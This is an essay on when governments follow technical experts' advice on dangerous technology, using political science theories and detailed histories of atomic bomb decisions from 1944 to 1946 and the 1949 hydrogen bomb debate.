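# Which Technical Experts Governments Listen To on Dangerous Technology

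## How experts advise governments, and when they are heeded

Governments often have to make decisions about powerful technologies that few of their officials understand. American presidents faced this problem with nuclear weapons after 1945, and many governments face it now with artificial intelligence (AI). They turn to technical experts, who frequently disagree. Some experts want to build faster, while others want limits, a delay or a deal with a rival country. Political scientists have studied for decades how such advice reaches decision-makers and when it changes what they do.

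Experts who disagree are often equally eminent. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who later helped design it, and Ernest Lawrence, a scientific leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, pressed for it. Both camps included people who had helped build the atomic bomb. President Truman went ahead with the programme. In 1963 the United States joined a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The physicist Hans Bethe had argued publicly for such a ban, and Teller had fought it. The physicists were as able in 1963 as they had been in 1949, so scientific standing can't fully explain which advice governments follow.

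### Two kinds of advice

A technical expert counts as a safety-minded adviser if, on the decision at hand, they urge limits, delay, safeguards or agreement with rivals, and as a hawkish adviser if they urge building faster or keeping a lead over a rival. These labels describe advice on one decision and are misleading as descriptions of people. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, then led the drafting of the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write the letter that led to the American bomb project, and by 1962 was proposing a lobby of scholars and scientists to change US arms policy. In *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command, pointed out that Edward Teller and Szilard both expected mutual deterrence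 to fail, although they agreed on very little.

Nuclear scientists with the same training disagreed sharply, mostly because they held different beliefs about the Soviet Union and arms races. Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, sorted them into three schools. The control school, which dates from the Franck Report of June 1945, a memorandum by bomb scientists at the University of Chicago, held that international agreement backed by inspection could prevent an arms race. By the late 1940s other scientists had lost much of that hope and formed the finite containment school. They accepted that the United States needed atomic bombs to contain the Soviet Union, but most of them were reluctant to call for ever more powerful weapons. Teller and Lawrence belonged to the third school, infinite containment. They thought control could work only in a completely open world,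 so the arms race would continue until the two countries settled the political quarrel behind it.

*American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a Federation of American Scientists essay named after Gilpin's book, points out that the line between control and finite containment was never sharp. Oppenheimer was on both sides. In a 1947 lecture, he praised the control proposals and lamented that the basis for them was disappearing.

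The scientists' dispute over a test ban had little to do with physics. Albert Latter had worked out that a small bomb set off in a large underground cavity could escape detection, and according to Wolk, scientists on both sides accepted the result. Bethe, who had taken part in the Geneva talks with Soviet scientists, thought the Soviets were sincere and the political gain was worth the risk. Teller thought nobody could police or enforce a complete ban. Wolk was writing for an Air Force readership and plainly sympathized more with Teller, but Gilpin's division of the scientists into three schools also suggests that physics was not the main source of disagreement. *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Gilpin's book, criticized him for leaving out the good case for the scientists who wanted a ban and for presenting political opinion as objective truth. That criticism is a good reason not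 to use the three schools to decide who was being realistic.

### How advice travels

Members of the GAC had a standing channel, a regular and recognised route to the person who decides. So did members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which worked from the White House from 1957 to 1973. Committee members see secret information and can speak before officials have settled on their options. In return, they are expected to keep their disagreements private, and they depend on the people they advise for their seats.

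Personal access to a leader can give experts even more influence, but that influence can also be easier to lose. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, scientists could go directly to President Eisenhower, who wanted their advice. Rigden suggests in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on national policy. That influence lasted until Eisenhower left office in January 1961.

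Government laboratories, and the studies that governments commission, give experts staff, data and the authority to say what will work. The notes to Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) describe one such study, Project Charles, whose organisers recruited twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The physicists concluded in three volumes that a defence against Soviet bombers was feasible and should begin promptly. But this support also makes experts dependent on government. A laboratory that relies on weapons budgets has a reason to find the next weapon promising, and its scientists' opponents will point that out.

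Experts who testify to a legislature put their views on the record and reach people who have their own power over budgets and treaties. But legislators choose the witnesses and the questions, and an administration has little reason to keep consulting someone who has just contradicted it in public.

Experts can campaign publicly without being invited to advise a government. The chemist Linus Pauling and the astronomer Carl Sagan used their reputations to turn public opinion against nuclear weapons. *Containing science*, a thesis on American scientists who opposed the arms race, reports that officials questioned the loyalty of some who objected on moral grounds. It also reports that scientists' image of their profession as objective and apolitical hindered activism in the first place.

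### Why governments listen

Peter Haas gave the best-known account of expert influence in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He argued that members of such a network, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

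In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders normally rely on habit and a sense of their own interests. In a crisis, routine procedures can stop working, and leaders may no longer be able to tell which course would help them or who their allies are, so they ask experts. The experts explain the problem and rule some options out, which narrows the choice before any formal decision. If members of the expert network then take posts inside the government, their views can outlast the crisis. Haas acknowledged that politics tends to settle the matter when experts split into factions, and that earlier studies had found that scientists had only a slight and short-lived effect on American policy.

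*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) reviews the research that followed. Experts had more influence during a crisis, when they had access to top decision-makers, when their goals fitted existing norms, and when their competitors were weak or divided. Cross's own hypothesis is that a network's internal cohesion largely explains its influence. Adler's study of American arms control experts makes that less certain. It describes factions that found common ground against shared rivals, yet their ideas became the basis for US negotiations with the Soviet Union and eventually for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Adler also writes that the American government "selected" those ideas, which leaves open the possibility that governments look among experts for the advice they want.

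John Kingdon's explanation, from 1984, puts more weight on timing. It grew out of an older view of organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a line quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Kingdon separated three more or less independent streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas that specialists work on, and political conditions such as the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, usually after a shock, and for a short time a determined advocate can join the three streams and change a settled policy, though most windows close before anyone does. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution may have to exist beforehand, because attention moves on too fast for anyone to start from scratch.

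Kingdon's framework has been applied mostly outside defence, which makes it a weaker guide to weapons policy. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. About two thirds dealt with health, governance or the environment, while defence and foreign relations shared the last fifth with more than a dozen other subjects. They also report the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on definitions. At least one nuclear case supports the framework. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis that combines Haas with Kingdon, found that American and Russian scientists shaped early nuclear cooperation in the chaos after the Soviet collapse, largely because of contacts they had made before it. Their influence later shrank as the Russians lost resources and bureaucratic interests deepened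 the divisions among them.

Macdonald's theory, in *Eisenhower's Scientists*, deals with rival groups of experts who want opposite things, a situation Haas and Kingdon say less about. Macdonald argues that experts gain the most influence when the subject is complex, leaders depend on them, and they take over the official channels of advice. Rivals whom they shut out have to wait until a policy window opens, then attack the incumbents' credibility, reach the leader themselves and redirect the agenda. Macdonald tested this on the Eisenhower administration's test-ban debate of 1954 to 1958. The theory gives the advantage to whichever group controls the official channels, whether safety-minded or hawkish, until something disturbs that control.

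Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that leaders pick experts who already agree with them. Haas acknowledged a body of political research that assumes leaders defer to technical advice only when it serves ends they already have. Leaders can also use advice they don't need, citing it to justify a decision or blaming it when the decision goes wrong. *Containing science* makes the harshest version of the argument, that when scientists gave technical reasons against nuclear weapons, the government promoted other scientists who gave technical reasons for them, leading to the "consistent defeat" of dissent.

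Haas replied that leaders don't always know where their interests lie, and that experts they bring in for political reasons sometimes push policy in directions the leaders didn't intend. Whether scientists met "consistent defeat" also depends on which goal is used to judge the outcome. The 1972 treaty was a poor result for scientists who wanted disarmament but a success for those who wanted arms control, and Adler notes that some who favoured disarmament had agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure.

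### Why influence is hard to measure

Expert advice influences a government when it changes what the government does. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the advice, so a decision that matches it doesn't prove influence, because the leader may have wanted that decision all along.

A decision that goes against experts' advice does not prove that they had no influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) is about lobbies, but the same problems arise with scientists. A group that fails to get what it wants may still have prevented something worse. Dür cites a forum of oil companies that a researcher judged not particularly influential, even though it had avoided a European compensation fund for oil pollution that it vehemently opposed. Rejected ideas can also be adopted later. The control school did not get its international system in 1946, but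 the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has carried out part of that school's programme through safeguards on civilian nuclear power.

Most researchers use process-tracing, which means following a decision step by step through documents and interviews. The main danger is that gaps in the record can be mistaken for a lack of influence, and much of the contact in secret weapons programmes left no public trace. Participants' own accounts are not much more reliable. Dür found that campaign groups complained about the power of business over European trade policy, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Haas's procedure takes more work. The researcher uses the experts' early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, traces whom they reached, identifies the credible alternatives that their advice closed off, and then compares periods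 and countries in which they were active with those in which they were not.

### Six factors

Six factors in this literature may affect whether governments heed experts. The first, stressed by both Haas and Macdonald, is a standing channel between experts and government. The second, raised by sceptics, is how well the advice fits what the leader already wants. Some of Haas's critics argue that experts get nowhere without political allies, which suggests a third factor, a sponsor with power of their own, such as an official, department or legislator, who argues the experts' case. The fourth is a triggering event, which usually opens what Kingdon calls a policy window. The fifth, agreement among the experts, comes from Haas and Cross, and the sixth, organised rival experts, comes from Macdonald. The last two are separate because a field can be split without anyone organising the dissenters,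 and a small, well-organised group can oppose a near-consensus.

| Factor | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing channel | Advisers with regular access change a decision, and the same advice fails once they lose access | The leader overrules advisers who have full access, or outsiders win without any |
| Fit with what the leader wants | The leader held the view before the advice arrived, or chose advisers for holding it | Records show the leader changing position after hearing the experts |
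| Sponsor | A proposal moves when a powerful official adopts it and stalls when that official leaves | Advice succeeds with no powerful backer, or fails despite one |
| Triggering event | A long-stalled proposal passes soon after a shock | Policy changes in quiet times, or stays put after a shock |
| Agreement among experts | United experts succeed where divided experts failed on a similar question | The leader rejects a near-unanimous view |
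| Organised rival experts | The leader's support weakens after rivals gain a hearing | Rivals organise, gain a hearing and change nothing |

These factors tend to occur together, so any single case is hard to interpret. A shock can produce a trigger, a new sponsor and an opening for rivals in the same month. A standing channel may itself be a sign of fit, since leaders appoint their own committees. Comparing decisions that share a president, a weapon or a year removes some of this confusion. A record of the leader's opinion, written before the experts gave advice, is about the best evidence of whether they persuaded the leader or the leader already agreed.

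## The atomic bomb scientists and the decisions of 1944 to 1946

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb tried to influence how their governments would use it, and during the war they mostly failed. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from this in their study *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ...". They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people aren't enough. In *Linkpost*, a review of the study, Langosco (2022) accepted only a weaker version, that people who want to influence institutions need to understand them well.

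### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had helped explain nuclear fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He learned how far the Americans had got when he visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and immediately began to worry about what would happen when the Soviet Union had one too. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviets about the project early, in the hope of making a later agreement possible. In a memo to Roosevelt, quoted in *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Bohr argued that countries would have to open up their industry and military preparations to one another in return for a guarantee of common security. He suggested that scientists could make the first unofficial contacts.

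Bohr had excellent access to Roosevelt and Churchill. Justice Felix Frankfurter of the Supreme Court took his ideas to Roosevelt in March 1944, according to the newsletter essay *Bohr Keeps Trying. It Goes Down Anyway*, and admirers later got him meetings with both leaders. Churchill angrily rejected the idea of approaching the Soviets. Roosevelt told Bohr in August that he favoured it and expected Churchill to come round. But in September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a secret agreement to keep the project secret, go on developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Einstein then suggested contacting leading scientists in other countries directly. CERN Courier reports that Bohr refused because he thought they should obey wartime security rules.

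The record doesn't show whether Roosevelt agreed with Bohr but gave way to an ally, or was just being pleasant to a famous visitor.

The same warning got further when insiders gave it. Vannevar Bush ran the American wartime research agency, and James Conant was his deputy. On 30 September 1944 they sent Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, a memo warning that secrecy would give only limited protection and that countries might race to build atomic weapons unless they shared information and accepted inspection. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a guide to the declassified documents, reports that two historians trace the memo to worry about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Harry Truman, president for less than two weeks, that the United States almost certainly couldn't keep its position indefinitely (*Memorandum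 discussed with the President*, Stimson, 1945). No one proposed detaining Bush and Conant for their view, but their memo didn't lead to an early approach to Moscow, and Stimson may have reached his own view without it.

### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Leo Szilard wanted to know what the bomb was now for. He was chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the bomb project's branch at the University of Chicago. In taped reminiscences, Szilard recalled seeing no point in asking Bush, Conant or General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army. Because of secrecy, there was nobody else he could ask below the president, so he wrote a memo for Roosevelt. In it he warned of an arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the bomb's use, called for international controls, and asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could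 give their views. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

Szilard knew nobody who knew Truman, but he reasoned that such a big project must employ someone from Kansas City, Truman's political base. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary sent him on to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, who held no office at the time but would soon be secretary of state.

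Szilard said that using the bomb on Japan might soon turn Russia into an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that a bomb programme could use low-grade ore, which a country that large almost certainly had. Byrnes also argued that Congress would want to see results for the two billion dollars already spent. Russian troops had moved into Hungary and Romania, and he thought a display of American military power might make Moscow easier to deal with, an idea that left Szilard "completely flabbergasted". Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes Byrnes's own account, in which he complained of his visitor's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking".

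Szilard was right about the ore. Most experts thought the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb, and *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* lists Groves among the few prominent outliers. But Byrnes had no obvious reason to believe a stranger over the general in charge, and his other two reasons were political, so Szilard couldn't refute them with physics. Szilard later conceded part of the argument, deciding that keeping the bomb secret would have achieved little because governments don't make policy until something forces them to.

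### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

The Army was furious about the visit. To calm things down, the Chicago laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to discuss the bomb's use. This gave the Chicago scientists an official way to give their views, but it came late. In early May Stimson had created the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on post-war policy. Its members included Bush, Conant, Byrnes and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy. On 31 May members discussed a demonstration over lunch and rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck's group finished its report ten days later.

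In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mainly on grounds of American security. They wrote that the United States couldn't keep its lead because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and Russia probably had uranium. Rivals might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. A bigger stockpile wouldn't help much, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The remaining options were international control or scattering the people and industry of America's big cities across the country. International control required trust, which a surprise attack on Japan could easily destroy. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it against Japan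 afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report also argued that if international control was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start by keeping quiet about the bomb while it built up a stockpile. This was a hawkish reason for a safety-minded recommendation, and it made the report harder to act on because, as the report admitted, a demonstration would start the race too. Its forecast was good, though, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

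Franck took the report to Washington, where he was falsely told that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a cover note that raised doubts about the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them. Stimson may never have read the report, though his assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June. Army censors inked over parts of every copy. A censor also reworded the scientists' statement that the decision shouldn't be left to "military tacticians alone", removing the reference to tacticians.

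Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer had a much better channel to the government as members of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. The committee asked them about a demonstration of the bomb. They replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and they claimed no "special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

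According to von Hippel, the committee had asked whether any demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender as effectively as bombing its cities. He objects that this wording left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. His objection is only partly fair to the panel, which also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. But the panel did judge a demonstration by whether it would end the war. Franck's group had wanted one mainly to keep an agreement possible afterwards, and a demonstration could have done that even if Japan had fought on.

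Oppenheimer seems to have thought that the Russians would understand the bombing if they were told in advance. Szilard, who saw him in Washington after visiting Byrnes, recalled that Oppenheimer asked him whether they would, and that he replied, "They'll understand it only too well."

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice on using the bomb. According to the Energy Department history published by OSTI, it also concluded that Truman should mention to Stalin, at the coming Potsdam conference, that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. This fell well short of the panel's one new request, which was to ask other countries how to cooperate. The committee's decision on using the bomb matched the panel's advice, but the committee had already made up its mind. The panel's standing channel gave it a hearing, but there is little sign that it changed the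 policy.

### The petition

By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. In his first petition, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Of the 59 people who signed it, hardly any were chemists. The chemists told Szilard that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than fighting on without it. He softened the text, and 70 people, including himself, signed the version of 17 July. In that version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

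Franck and others would sign only if the petition went through regular channels. Szilard suspected that officials would hold it until the war ended, but he gave in and handed it to Compton. On 24 July Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and urged him to hurry. Nichols delivered it to Groves the next day, and Groves kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and never saw it. The Interim Committee's secretary wrote in 1946 that forwarding the petition would have served "no useful purpose" because the "proper authorities" had already settled the question.

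Compton had enclosed a poll of 150 Chicago scientists, which didn't help Szilard. The most popular choice, and Compton's own, was a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before the weapon was fully used. An official could easily have read that as support for dropping one bomb and waiting.

### How much was still open in summer 1945

Historians disagree about whether there was still a decision to influence. Burr summarizes the older positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice between diplomacy and force. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Groves's briefing paper for Truman in April 1945 supports Bernstein and Norris, since it described Japan as the target planners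 had always expected.

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. In his account, Truman's one major decision was to support Stimson in sparing the city of Kyoto, and he misunderstood it. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, explains that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, so Truman believed that Hiroshima was a military target. The bombing of Nagasaki apparently surprised Truman, and the next day he ordered the atomic bombings to stop.

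Part of the case rests on Stimson's notes on his briefings, which, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein says never record him telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians. Notes can be incomplete, and Burr's documents show that Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he had doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians. But that conversation was about area bombing in general, so Truman could still have misunderstood Hiroshima. Wellerstein also makes the broader point that nobody presented Truman with an open question about whether to use the bomb. This fits the older research well. It also fits the 1963 press report *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, which found no sign in the project's files that Truman ever made an affirmative decision.

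If that's right, Szilard was petitioning Truman about a choice that Truman didn't think he was making. Smaller questions were still open, such as which city to bomb, whether to give a warning, what to tell Stalin and what terms to offer Japan. Stimson won on the first when he saved Kyoto. Bard wrote a memo on 27 June asking for a preliminary warning to Japan, but the plan didn't change. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, wanted to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Stimson was sympathetic, but Byrnes opposed the promise, and Grew lost the argument.

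### The scientists' campaign after the war

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and Congress would make the next decision. The War Department had drafted a bill on the control of nuclear research, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored. Younger scientists feared that it would put even university research under military secrecy, but Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly.

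Von Hippel describes how the younger scientists organised at Chicago, Los Alamos and other sites and sent representatives to Washington. Within a month they had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and had a small office run by volunteers. Szilard also campaigned in the press and in Congress. Legislators and journalists were keen to meet the people who had built the bomb. By the end of 1945 the May-Johnson bill had stalled. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Groves suspected Szilard had written. The act put nuclear energy under a civilian commission.

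Three of the four panel members had backed the losing side, so a standing channel doesn't explain this result. The scientists could now appeal to a public that had just learned about the bomb, and to legislators who could block the War Department and needed someone to explain the subject. Their request was also much easier to grant than their wartime one, since a civilian commission didn't require trusting the Soviet Union. But the act gave control to civilians, not to scientists, as Palladium points out, and von Hippel writes that the scientists' influence faded quickly once public interest fell and they went back to research and teaching.

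International control was harder to secure. On 17 August 1945 the Scientific Panel, which had disclaimed competence in politics in June, wrote to Stimson about future atomic work and national security, urging him to seek international arrangements that would prevent another war (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*). Byrnes still opposed international control. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him saying in October that he felt closest to Groves's views and thought it too early to discuss cooperation. Yet in December he agreed in Moscow to pursue atomic control through the United Nations, and in January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to prepare an American position.

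Acheson's committee gave the detailed work to a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist and supplied much of the plan. Franck's group had suggested rationing uranium ore among countries or keeping account of every pound mined. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, went further and proposed an international agency that would carry out the dangerous activities itself, such as mining uranium and producing bomb material, and leave safer work to national and private research. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered little hope of security. The plan would require the United States to give up some of its secrets.

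This influenced American policy but didn't produce an agreement. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The Soviets wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled. Oppenheimer's original version might not have done better. Stalin had started his own bomb programme in 1943 and gave it top priority after Hiroshima.

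### Did the scientists need decision-making posts?

Burja and Lerangis are right that Bohr and Szilard had access and arguments and still failed to get the decisions they wanted. But Bard and Grew also failed, despite their senior posts, and the young scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill succeeded without any. Burja and Lerangis could answer that they only said "reliably", and that one victory in Congress isn't reliable influence. Read that way, however, their claim tells us almost nothing, because few people reliably control a decision except those who make it.

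Langosco's weaker version explains more, and Bush's career is the best evidence for it. In 1940 Bush lined up support from the military, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide, Harry Hopkins, before he asked Roosevelt for a new research organisation. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. Bush then strongly defended its official channels, even against scientists who wanted to build faster. When Lawrence pressed him in 1941 to speed up work on fission, Bush told him to use the internal procedure or stay outside it. Conant cut off a British scientist who made a similar plea, because it was "out of channels".

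Szilard was an outsider in Washington, which hurt him both when he sought a bomb programme in 1939 and when he sought restraint in 1945. In 1939, Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter and passed the matter to a committee, which authorised $6,000. The large sums came two years later, after an official British report had reached Bush, who eventually delivered the big programme Szilard had asked for. In 1945, Truman passed Szilard to Byrnes, and this time no official as powerful as Bush took up his case.

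If Szilard had understood Washington better, he might have looked for such a sponsor sooner or asked for something smaller, like a warning. The same knowledge would have helped Bohr less, because he had already reached the two men who could grant his request, and one of them was firmly against it.

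## The hydrogen bomb decision and the removal of Oppenheimer, 1949 to 1954

By 1949 Oppenheimer had the official standing that Szilard had lacked in 1945. He chaired the GAC, whose members included Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Truman rejected the committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb, and less than five years later the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

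An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use a fission explosion to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, with no obvious limit. Scientists expected to need tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen, to start the reaction. Making tritium would take up reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

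In 1949 nobody knew how to make the hydrogen bomb design work, and few people were trying. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites Teller's recollection that only three senior physicists had worked on it since 1947, none for more than eight months.

The Soviet test came at about the time most physicists had predicted, but it still shocked officials. The GAC met the week Truman announced the test and decided not to recommend anything yet. Oppenheimer thought the public's reaction would matter more than the test itself, and he planned to return to the subject in December. A campaign for the hydrogen bomb forced the committee to meet sooner.

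### The GAC report of October 1949

Besides questions about physics, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether the weapon would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the committee's nine members discussed this on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort to build the weapon but couldn't conclude that the country should not make it.

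The members arrived divided. A week earlier Oppenheimer had told Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday Conant opposed it on moral grounds, while Fermi thought the United States had to explore it and then decide separately whether to use it. By Sunday all eight opposed a crash programme. David Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, believed that without Conant the committee might well have supported one.

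The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more atomic weapons. It wanted the commission to study new plants and the use of low-grade ores to produce more fissile material, and not to dismiss projects for being expensive. It asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use on or near the battlefield. It also backed the "booster", a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel added, if tests planned for 1951 went well.

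No member present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super. The committee explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Even so, it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support his moral objections. York (1975) replied in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the forecast could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew at the time. York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller campaigned for.

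The committee also made the moral argument in the technical part of the report, writing that the Super could not be used only against military targets and that it went much further than the atomic bomb towards "exterminating civilian populations". All eight members agreed that an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment", but they disagreed about whether to renounce the weapon unconditionally.

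Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed a majority annex stating that the United States should never produce a super bomb. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that if the Soviets used a super bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war" by holding back.

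Fermi and Rabi signed a minority annex that was harsher about the weapon, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but more cautious about policy. They wanted Truman to declare the programme wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by anyone who cheated, even without inspectors.

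Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both annexes. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, it isn't clear why Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. The members also didn't explain why they had accepted slow research on the Super since 1947 but wanted to renounce it just after the Soviets got the atomic bomb.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to Truman on 21 November that opponents of the hydrogen bomb called it uniquely terrible but also doubted its military value. He asked why they singled it out if it did no more than existing bombs, and argued that if it was vastly more destructive, its military role looked decisive.

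Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology and one of the six who signed the majority annex, gave the best answer to this in a December letter to Lilienthal. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Few targets were that large, and about thirty atomic bombs could destroy any realistic one. Each Super would use fissile material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. A weapon could therefore kill far more people without being far more useful. But that would still be a real saving, and McMahon could add that a Super might miss by ten miles and still destroy its target.

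### How the advocates reached Truman

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, started the campaign inside the government. In a memo on 5 October, he urged his colleagues to make an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He took the memo to McMahon and sent it to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later. Galison and Bernstein think Truman had probably never had to consider the hydrogen bomb before that autumn.

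At Berkeley, Lawrence, the physicist Luis Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer had independently come to the same view. On 7 October Lawrence and Alvarez met Teller and others at Los Alamos, who thought the project had a good chance if there was plenty of tritium. Lawrence and Alvarez then went to Washington, where on 10 October they told McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. They had little evidence for this beyond the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza's expertise in light elements and the argument that a country that couldn't match American production of atomic bombs had a reason to try for something bigger.

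McMahon encouraged them, and a week later he gave the commission much the same warning. Lawrence and Alvarez also lobbied the commissioners. Only Lilienthal resisted, turning his chair to look out the window. Meanwhile, Teller circulated an open letter at Los Alamos, arguing that the American position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first.

The GAC report briefly seemed to settle the matter. Alvarez, who was not invited to the meeting, waited at the entrance, had lunch with Oppenheimer and went home believing the programme was dead. The committee's members went home too, which Rabi later regretted because the advocates kept working. On 1 November McMahon had what one diarist called "a rather violent discussion" with the commissioners. York names McMahon's staff chief, William Borden, among those who set out to win over the whole government.

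On 9 November the commissioners sent Truman their advice. They split three to two, although all five accepted the same technical premises, according to the memo in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working, would take at least three years, and was probably within Soviet reach in about the same time.

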